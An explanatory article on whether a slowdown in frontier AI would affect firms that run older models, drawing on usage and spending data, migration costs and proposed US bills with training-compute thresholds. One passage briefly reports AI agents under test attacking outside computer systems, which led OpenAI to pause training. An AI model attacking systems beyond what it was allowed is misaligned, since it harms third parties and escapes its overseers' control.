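# Would a slowdown in frontier AI affect firms that run only older models?

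## Frontier models, older models and what a slowdown means

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date, so the label shifts as more capable models appear. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed the idea. Some people in the software business replied that ordinary companies would hardly notice a slowdown. One executive gave the reason in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, saying that most of these companies do not use the most advanced models.

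When a customer of an imaginary car insurer reports an accident, the claims software sends the customer's statement, the garage's estimate and the policy wording to a language model. The model returns a summary and a suggested next step for a human adjuster. It is still on sale, but it is an older model because its developer has since released two generations of more capable models. The staff know its typical mistakes, and nobody at the firm is asking for a newer model. Would a slowdown at the leading laboratories change anything for this insurer?

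A slowdown in frontier AI would almost certainly not affect firms that run only older models on the day it was announced. Whether it would affect them a year or two later is less obvious, because that depends on which models they run and on what has slowed. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "non-frontier" and "slowdown" to mean different things.

### Training and inference

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls these numbers weights, though they are also commonly called parameters. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units.

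Training sets a model's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. When training ends, the weights are fixed numbers stored in a file.

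Inference means running that finished file. The claims software sends in a statement, and a computer converts it into numbers, carries out a long series of multiplications with the weights, and turns the result into a summary. This process does not change the weights. To keep processing claims, the insurer needs the file, some chips, electricity and a company willing to operate the chips. It could continue even if all model training stopped.

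The commentators' reply is right to that extent, but training and inference are not completely separate. Developers often fine-tune a model after release, training it further on a smaller set of data to fix faults or keep it up to date. A broad enough halt would end those updates. Training and inference also compete for computing power, so chips freed by a halt in training could serve customers, and a chip shortage could hurt both.

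AI systems can keep improving even if pre-training stops. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. A firm can also improve the software around the model, often called the harness, which supplies tools, memory, documents and instructions, without changing the model's weights.

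### Four kinds of firm

The insurer in the example depends on an older closed model, which customers can reach only through its developer's service or a cloud company's, without ever holding the weights. Nearly everything the claims desk relies on therefore runs on another company's machines, at a price that company sets. The provider can also set a retirement date, after which it no longer serves the model. According to VKTR, a trade publication, the provider usually runs the old and new models side by side, moves customers across gradually, and then puts the old model's hardware to other uses. In the meantime, the customer must check that its instructions to the model still produce the right results, retrain employees and rewrite its documentation. A firm that has built its own software on the model must also carry out the migration itself. An insurer that never wanted a newer model will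 therefore probably have to switch to one.

Suppose instead that the insurer had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and ran it on its own computers. No supplier could then retire it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a safety problem, since nobody can recall such a model after release, but it is the main attraction for a firm that doesn't want its software to change. The firm still has to obtain hardware, power and people who can keep the system running and secure. The hardware need not be new. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026), which relays research by the analysts Omdia, notes that older chips are staying in service because they run small and mid-sized models cheaply. This firm comes closest to being unaffected by a slowdown, at least for the model it already has. For a better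 model, it must wait until a developer trains one and releases the weights.

Other firms use a recent lower-tier model, built to be smaller and cheaper than its maker's best. Such a model is non-frontier but not old, and it may well outperform the flagship of two years earlier. The Next Web (2026) describes companies choosing models by task, cost and control because their bills can run to millions of dollars a month. Many also use routing software, which sends each request to the model that suits it.

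A firm like this counts on a steady supply of new cheap models, which in one respect makes it more dependent on the frontier than any other firm, even though it looks independent. Developers make many of those models by distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. But distillation needs a teacher that already exists, and it cannot by itself push the best capabilities further. With no new teachers, small models could go on closing the gap to the old ones for a while, though it is hard to say how long.

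Some firms use only earlier machine learning. A typical example is an insurer's fraud score, a statistical model trained on the firm's own past claims that estimates the probability that each new claim is false. It cannot summarise a document or write a letter. The firm or its software vendor can retrain it on fresh claims with ordinary computers, without involving a frontier laboratory. The score does depend on new claims resembling old ones, so it gets worse if fraudsters change their methods, even though nobody has altered the program.

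Companies mix these kinds of model. One insurer may use a closed model to summarise claims, a cheap recent one to answer customers' questions and a fraud-scoring model from 2019 in the background, so it makes more sense to consider a slowdown's effect on each use of AI than on the firm as a whole.

### Four kinds of slowdown

A laboratory trains, tests and releases a model, and then somebody runs it in a data center for a claims desk to use. The measures that people call a slowdown act at different stages of this process.

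**A halt to training.** In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Agents under test had attacked outside computer systems (the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident), and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI also suspended some inference, but the suspension applied to research clusters, where models could run code or reach the internet. Astra still came out on September 3, according to CNA's *'Trading chaos for reliability'*. A halt this short and this early in development can end without affecting customers, though a year-long halt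 presumably would affect them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but still urges the industry to slow down. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean a slower rate of improvement while training continues. One of Anthropic's own measures applies for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. The rule affects the development of the next model, so a customer could notice it only if that model arrived somewhat later or improved somewhat less.

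The slowdown is also hard to check from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. It also notes that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but still released one finished product in September and two more in November. Nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. The commentary nevertheless accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

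A slowdown can take the form of a delayed release, in which the developer has a new model but the public cannot use it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's account, quoted in Tech Trenches, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research itself is unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities. That would widen the gap between what laboratories have and what their customers have, which a halt to training does not do. The developer could still distil a withheld model into smaller products, but outsiders who depend on access to its outputs could not.

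A withdrawal hurts customers more than a delay, because they lose a model they have already built on. This happened in June 2026, when the US government had Anthropic take its Fable model offline. *AI #173*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, called the episode a pause in deployment, which is separate from a pause in training.

**A limit on computing capacity.** In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order that created the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reported that by December a bill with strict rules for data centers was also on its way to her desk. A federal bill from March 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would stop both the construction and the upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress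 passes safety and other standards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, calls this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". But according to the summary in Legisletter's *Bill seeks sweeping AI data center freeze* (2026), the bill covers facilities "used for AI at scale", which includes running a finished model for millions of customers as well as training a new one.

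*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Associated Press, published by PBS, 2026) gives the bill little chance of passing. Existing data centers would keep running under it, so the insurer could keep using its model. But demand for inference could keep growing while the country's supply of machines stayed roughly the same, and the claims desk would be competing with everyone else for the same chips. Of all these measures, a cap on data centers is the one that directly affects inference, even for an old model summarising car accidents.

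### How an effect could reach the firm

A law could directly cover the insurer's model. Any binding slowdown has to define which models it covers, and one way is to set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Because that number does not fall as a model ages, a former frontier model might remain above a fixed threshold long after better models have overtaken it. A rule that applies only to new training, or only to the most capable current models, would not cover it. Depending on its wording, a rule on new training could cover a firm that fine-tunes a model, since fine-tuning is a form of training.

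A slowdown also affects firms through later improvements, but more slowly, because new capabilities take time to get from the frontier to the models a given firm uses. Suppose this lag is 18 months for the insurer. If the frontier slows today and the lag stays the same, the insurer sees normal progress for another year and a half before it notices the slowdown. But the lag may change. If makers of cheap and open models keep working at full speed while the leaders hold back, they catch up, and the insurer could go even longer without noticing.

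Availability and price could move in either direction. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares the market to car model years: older capabilities quickly become cheap while the newest stay expensive. If that pattern holds, a slowdown would mean that today's best models take longer to become cheap. By contrast, a startup founder told CNA to expect existing tools to become faster, cheaper and more consistent once companies stop rushing out new ones. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether prices fall mainly because better models are released or because providers learn to run the same model more efficiently. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), critics worry that a slowdown would entrench the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. That could weaken the pressure to lower prices.

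Even a firm whose only AI is a fraud-scoring model is affected by the models other people use. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells tools for detecting AI forgeries, told PYMNTS that autonomous agents already file a claim, forge the supporting paperwork and pass the voice check on the follow-up call. Colman has a product to sell, but the risk he describes depends on the fraudsters' models rather than the insurer's. A slowdown that held back the fraudsters' tools would help the insurer, but one that bound only some developers might not. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described such a split among developers in August 2026.

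## Which models firms run in production

Maya Mikhailov, chief executive and co-founder of Savvi AI, told PYMNTS in September 2026 that most enterprise customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with." She probably knows customers' habits well, but she presumably also does better if they keep buying AI whatever happens at the frontier. She gave no count of the models they use. The article supported her claim with the finding that the top 1% of businesses supply most of the model companies' enterprise revenue, but that finding doesn't show which models firms run.

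A firm that doesn't use the best models may be keeping an old one, like the insurer's claims desk, or buying recent, cheap ones. The second choice leaves it more exposed to a slowdown. The most detailed public figures come from Vercel and Ramp, two American companies that can see other businesses' AI traffic and bills. Their figures seem at first to conflict with the idea that most businesses run old models.

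### How old the models are

Vercel sells hosting and other services to software developers. Its AI Gateway passes requests from a customer's program to the model the customer has chosen, from any of several laboratories, and Vercel publishes monthly totals. The first report in the series, the *AI Gateway production index*, covered seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. Vercel measures volume in tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that models read and write and that providers bill for. It calculates spending from each laboratory's list prices, without discounts.

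Teams on the gateway change models quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the traffic in Anthropic's Sonnet line by its first full month on sale, even though earlier versions were still available. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that 81% of tokens in July 2026 went to models that had not been on the gateway six months before. Most tokens in the September report went to models less than four months old, according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*. By the November report, most traffic ran on models less than two months old, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. A typical model peaked within four weeks of launch, and Vercel put its half-life at about six weeks.

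Taken literally, a six-week half-life means that a model's use halves every six weeks after its peak, leaving about one four-hundredth of the peak after a year. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model then about a year old, was still among the most widely used paid models in the November report, at 20%. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, was at 22%. These percentages appear to count teams, many of which use several models, whereas the half-life comes from token traffic. A team that sends Haiku 4.5 a few thousand requests a month counts as much toward the 20% as a team that sends it millions. Many companies can therefore still be using an old model when it accounts for very little of the total traffic.

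A new model is often not a frontier model. The most used model on the gateway in July was V4 Flash, the cheapest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which handled nearly a fifth of all tokens at about a sixteenth of the average price. OpenAI's volume also grew that month, and 85% of the growth came from GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. OpenAI had already released a successor to that family, GPT-5.6.

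In the September report, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens for 14% of spending, which implies that their tokens cost about an eighth as much as those of closed models. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens for less than 4% of spending. Only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production that month, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A few customers with very large volumes must have produced much of the open-weight total.

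Vercel's customers are also unusual because they build software and have chosen a service that makes switching models easy. In April, consumer applications produced 63% of their tokens and business applications 30%. An insurer with a direct contract for one approved model has little reason to use a gateway, so it would not appear in the data.

The closest evidence to a direct test of Mikhailov's claim comes from OpenRouter, another gateway. The venture investor Tunguz matched its most popular models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, a measure of general capability, over 30 weeks up to late May 2026. About 84% of tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best model on OpenRouter's list that week. In one week of August, six models handled 80% of the volume. They averaged about 77% of the frontier score, at a fortieth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable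 5. But as Tunguz acknowledges, the data leave out traffic that goes straight to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which probably includes much of the frontier use.

### How much of the money goes to frontier models

Ramp supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see what its customers pay AI companies. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, its sample consists of more than 70,000 US businesses. For individual models, Ramp can use daily token records from a smaller group of firms that manage their AI spending through one of its products. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian notes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that this group leans somewhat towards technology firms.

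Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% at its August peak to 45%, which was still higher than at the start of July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The figure spread widely in September, though the newsletter Big Technology described it as a share of AI dollars. Frontier models cost more per token, so their share of spending is larger. It was 69.5% in October, up from 67.7%, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

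Whether firms run frontier models depends on how "frontier" is defined. Ramp's October list consists of Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, although Fable is Anthropic's most capable line. A month after Fable 5 came out, it accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens. Mikhailov's claim holds up well, even in Ramp's technology-heavy group, if "state of the art" means the single best model on sale. But the firms in Ramp's data spend most of their money on the state of the art if the term covers each maker's premium models.

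In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and they are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, firms in the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median across all firms was $16.32. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support had reached 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian considers it a good candidate for cheaper, faster models.

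Other estimates of the concentration are lower. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) cites a finding by the data firm YipitData that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers generated 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. The two estimates cover different sets of customers, which may explain much of the gap. Even on the lower estimate, a very small number of firms has a large effect on any total measured in dollars.

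### Firms, tokens and money

Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Ninety-nine of them spend 1 each on older models, and one spends 200 on frontier models. Then 99% of firms run only older models, but those models receive only about a third of total spending (99 of 299).

Counting tokens gives another result. Suppose an older model's tokens cost 1 per unit and a frontier model's cost 10. The 99 small firms buy 99 units between them, and the big spender buys 20, so older models handle 99 of the 119 units, or 83%. The non-frontier share of this economy is therefore 99% by number of firms, 83% by tokens and 33% by spending.

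Most of the apparent conflict arises because Mikhailov was talking about firms, while Vercel and Ramp mainly publish shares of tokens and spending. A coding company that uses billions of tokens can outweigh thousands of claims desks in those totals. The rest comes from differences in the samples, since developers who pay for a gateway are much quicker to switch models than a typical business is.

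Ramp's published shares don't show how many firms use frontier models. If the top 1% provide 80% of total spending and frontier models receive about 70% of that total, the top 1% could account for all frontier spending. But the other 99% could also be spending their entire 20% on frontier models while the top 1% buy a mixture.

Earlier in 2026 the median firm spent $11.38 per employee per month on AI, which Ramp compared to the price of a seat on a business subscription to ChatGPT or Claude. The typical firm may therefore be using AI through a chat subscription. Subscribers generally get whichever models the provider currently offers on their plan, so employees may be using quite new models that nobody at the firm chose. In Ramp's October data, 43% of businesses paid for no AI, though their employees may use free tools or software with AI built in.

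Firms that use open-weight models tend to be heavy AI users who add them to closed ones. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 5.8% of the AI-buying businesses in its data used platforms that serve open-weight models in June. Using such a platform is Ramp's best available proxy for open-weight use. These businesses spent about 23 times as much per employee on AI as the median AI buyer, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Firms that download one model and keep it for years are probably rare, although these figures would not include a firm that runs a model entirely on its own machines.

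Mikhailov is probably right that most firms make little use of the best model on sale. The stronger claim, that most firms run old models, has much less support. Most of the traffic that can be observed goes to recent models, many of which are cheap.

The biggest gap in this evidence is on large regulated firms. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cites an August 2026 PYMNTS Intelligence survey in which 95% of financial firms reported broad or embedded use of newer AI in their data and technology work. That figure measures how widely these firms use AI, so a bank could be in the 95% whether its model came out last month or two years ago.

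### Why firms stay with a model

VentureBeat's October 2026 survey covered people working on AI projects at firms with at least 100 employees. Playtech's Romanian article *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI* reports that 47% of the respondents' organisations had replaced the model inside a production system in the previous 12 months while keeping the application around it. The other 53% presumably include many that ran the same model all year, though some may not have had a system in production for that long.

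Among the organisations that switched, 70% needed at least several weeks of extra engineering work, and 36% needed more than a month. 13% described the change as almost effortless. The new model performed at least as well as the old one in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, performance fell, the firm had to rebuild part of the application, or it went back to the original model.

Switching models can take more than the one-line change Vercel describes. That line names the model, but a production system also contains instructions, tools and tests that developers fitted to the old model's behavior. According to Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, changing models can alter response times, spending and failure rates without any obvious change in the code. Suppose the insurer's old model tends to misread handwritten repair estimates, and the adjusters have learned to check those. A newer model might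 make fewer mistakes overall but make them in the policy wording, which the adjusters don't check.

Good tests can shorten migrations between models. Moative describes a team at Tursio that assembled test queries of varying complexity, added cases that had failed before, and ran automatic checks across model versions. The tests cut the team's migrations from months of trial and error to a repeatable cycle of several weeks. That is still slow compared with the turnover on a gateway where a typical model's usage peaks within four weeks.

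Regulated firms have more to check, according to an opinion article in Kiplinger by John O'Connell, who runs a consultancy for wealth managers. Examiners question banks about data governance and oversight of suppliers, hospitals must answer to auditors about patient data, and drugmakers must validate any system that touches a clinical trial or a manufacturing line. O'Connell cites an average of close to 15 weeks for legal review of an AI contract. A large enterprise can take nine to ten months to get from first evaluation to signature, and 12 to 24 months to get from evaluation to production.

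These durations apply to a new deployment. A bank that already has a contract may be able to adopt the same provider's next model after validating it, without negotiating again. But a bank that validates one exact version at the start and takes 12 to 24 months to deploy it will be running an older model from the first day. Such a bank would find a three-month frontier slowdown hard to notice. The slowdown might help it slightly, because its model would be less out of date at launch.

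Contracts do not seem to stop firms from switching models. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian reports that businesses told him they negotiate with OpenAI and Anthropic from a strong position and that the terms are not very restrictive. This is hearsay from one economist's contacts, but it suggests that the effort of testing and approving a new model deters switching more than any legal commitment does.

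Cost is another reason to avoid frontier models. Big Technology gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, against $1.25 and $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark. If the claims software sends 5,000 tokens and gets back a 500-token summary for each claim, a million claims cost $75,000 with Astra and about $8,400 with Muse Spark. For routine car accidents, Astra's summaries may not be enough of an improvement to justify the difference.

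Many companies seem to have made a similar calculation. In an interview for Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026), Kharazian said that companies now set defaults that steer employees away from frontier models and increasingly use mid-tier models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet.

Cost does not always keep a firm on an old model. A new version can cost less than the one it replaces, as Claude Fable 5.2 did by 20%, so a firm that cares mainly about price may switch often. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens on Vercel's gateway in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix between the two months. Firms that care most about predictable behaviour have the strongest reason to keep an old model.

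### When a supplier changes the model

A firm can also be wrong about which model it runs. If an insurer bought its claims software from a vendor, the vendor probably chose the model and can switch to another without any change to the insurer's invoice.

This arrangement is common enough to distort the figures on who uses frontier models. Two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to PYMNTS. Their customers use Anthropic's models but pay the makers of the tools. In the example economy, the firm that spends 200 might put its frontier model into software it sells to 60 of the other firms. Then 61 of the 100 firms would be using a frontier model, but only one would be paying a laboratory.

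Routing software takes the choice of model further from the user. In August, Ramp (2026) launched its own service, Router.com, which sends each request to the cheapest model that meets a required standard. Ramp continuously tests new models on its own engineering work and automatically adds the successful ones to the service's defaults, although customers can set their own rules instead. A software vendor that accepted the defaults could give its customers a new model without deciding to. The service also gives Ramp, like Vercel, a commercial interest in firms switching models often.

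A single product may also combine several models. One of Adobe's marketing agents uses a cheaper model to select the relevant information and passes the request to a larger one, according to Playtech. In April, Vercel's heaviest customers, those with more than 10 million requests a month, regularly used an average of 35 models each. Vercel says they can redistribute traffic within hours if one provider raises its prices or has an outage. A vendor that switches models this way could not easily tell the insurer which model handled a particular claim, let alone promise that the same one would handle the next.

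The insurer needs to know whether its vendor uses a fixed version of the model. Some providers offer both a dated version, which stays the same until it is retired, and a general name that points to the latest release. If the claims software uses a dated version, the insurer does run an old model. If it uses the general name or a router, the insurer has been receiving newer models, and a slowdown in releases could soon affect it.

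## Which systems the slowdown proposals would cover

Suppose the insurer learns from its vendor that the claims software uses a dated version of an older model. A slowdown law could still cover that model, depending on how the law defined the systems it applied to, but coverage alone might not affect the insurer. If the law only stopped developers from training covered models, the claims desk would carry on as before. If it also stopped people from modifying them, the insurer could no longer fine-tune the model on its new policy wordings. The insurer would lose the model only if the law banned its use.

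Most of the proposals since 2023 would restrict training or release but not use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which two members of Congress introduced in September 2026, would also restrict modification. Some of its clauses apply based on what a system can do, regardless of its age.

### An open letter, a statement and two essays

In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". According to a bill text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the data-center bill, quotes the letter's central demand that all laboratories stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had come out the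 same month as the letter. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

The 2023 request to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 was narrow at the time. It covered only the training of a handful of future models, so everyone could have kept using GPT-4 and less powerful models. But the threshold was fixed, and models have long since passed it. A developer's cheapest model today may well be more powerful than GPT-4, so a permanent law with the same threshold would now stop the training of small models that ordinary firms buy. This didn't matter in 2023 because the request was for a six-month pause.

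In 2025, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other prominent figures called for a different kind of limit, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the word usually refers to a theoretical AI that surpasses both current models and any future system that only equals human reasoning. A model that summarises car accidents falls far short of that. It is hard to decide when development of superintelligence begins, since a laboratory might get there by training a series of ordinary flagship models, each somewhat better than the one before.

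In the September essay, Amodei argues that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about the risks of models that can. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The plan has no threshold for models. It applies to "frontier AI companies", so it would not cover an insurer, whatever model the insurer runs.

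In the November essay, Amodei outlines a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build the next generation of AI. A speed limit on it would restrict how a laboratory uses its own new model for research on that model's successor. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a short, voluntary version of such a limit. No insurer uses its claims model for this research, so even a much longer wait would affect an insurer only by delaying later models. Amodei has a commercial reason to favour rules that don't restrict sales of existing models, but on this point his proposal also suits the insurer.

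### Bills that regulate developers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, also defines its scope mainly by company. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which wants the bill changed, describes three tiers of developer: frontier, large and very large. Large developers would have to publish a framework that sets out their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their security for model weights and their deployment decisions. An independent auditor would check each year whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework itself is good enough, including for models used only internally.

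A developer counts as very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, including its affiliates. A big insurer may well meet the revenue threshold, but it will not have spent $10 billion on AI development. A firm that doesn't develop frontier models would have no duties under this bill, whether it runs the newest model or one from 2023.

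The bill could still affect a customer through its emergency powers, which would let the government impose restrictions if catastrophic risk is imminent. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* quotes Trahan telling CNN that the government could step in if a model is capable of catastrophic risk. That condition could apply to a model of any age. An order against a model already on sale could leave its customers in the same position as Fable's customers in June, though a claims model two generations behind the frontier would be an unlikely target. Another House member, Josh Gottheimer, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks outside audits are not enough. That review would presumably apply to new models before their release.

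Scripps News also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The provider of a closed model can already do this because it runs the machines, so the Act would formalise an existing ability. The requirement is much harder to meet for an open-weight model, since the developer cannot switch off a copy on the insurer's own computer. If the duty extended to downloaded copies, developers might stop publishing the weights of their best models. The insurer would keep its current copy but might wait a long time for a better one.

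An older Senate bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, does define the models it covers. They are systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program for these systems, and developers would have to take part before deploying one. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a minimum penalty of $1 million a day for non-compliance. Because the bill sets a condition on release, it would slow the frontier only as much as testing delayed releases.

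S. 2938 defines a developer broadly. In the text at Congress.wiki, the term includes a person who "owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system. An insurer that calls a model through its provider's service does neither, but one that downloads a covered open-weight model and retrains it heavily on its own claims might be a developer under the bill, with the same duties as the laboratory that built the model. It is less clear whether an insurer that only holds a downloaded copy owns the system, because the original developer usually keeps the copyright and grants a licence.

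### Measuring training compute

Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a language model the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token in the training data. When the network processes a token, it multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

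Take two open-weight models that Meta released in 2024. One has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

The other has 405 billion parameters and saw 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a lower threshold than S. 2938. The House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one that took at least 10^25 operations to train, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The table applies both thresholds to Meta's two models and to two invented ones, one a small recent model trained on a great deal of data and the other a large flagship.

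| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | At least 10^25? | More than 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024, smaller | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Meta, 2024, larger | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented small model | 30 billion | 60 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented flagship | 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

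Meta's larger model exceeds the House bill's threshold of 10^25 almost fourfold, even though it is far behind today's frontier and a slowdown is not supposed to affect firms that still run it. The hypothetical small model also exceeds the threshold, despite having fewer than half the parameters of Meta's smaller model, because its developer trained it on four times as much text. A threshold of 10^25 can therefore cover both old models and small new ones. Biometric Update interprets the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938 as deliberately high, so that it covers frontier-class models and not routine commercial AI. The threshold does separate the two in the table, but how long it would continue to do so depends on how fast routine models grow.

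A regulator would need to fill some gaps in the formula. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only those. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time, trained on 20 trillion tokens, comes to 4.8 × 10^24 operations. That is below the House bill's threshold, although the model is larger than Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The formula also leaves out the computation that reinforcement learning uses to generate many attempts for the algorithm to score, and any extra computation a model may do when it answers a question.

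Customers often can't calculate a model's training compute, because developers of closed models tend not to publish the number of parameters or training tokens. The insurer would have to rely on its provider or a public list to find out whether its claims model was over the threshold.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard, the House bill would prohibit anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, or deploying one that was still unreleased.

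That list does not include running a released model. If the insurer has downloaded Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, it could presumably keep using it to summarise claims throughout the pause, and a customer of a closed model could do the same as long as the provider kept serving it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* similarly concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

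The restriction would, however, affect fine-tuning. Suppose the insurer wants to train its copy on 100 million tokens of past claims. By the same formula, this would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/156,000 of the computation used to train the original. The insurer still could not do it, because the restriction as reported depends on whether the system is covered, regardless of how small the change is. A competitor using Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, which falls below the threshold, could fine-tune as often as it liked.

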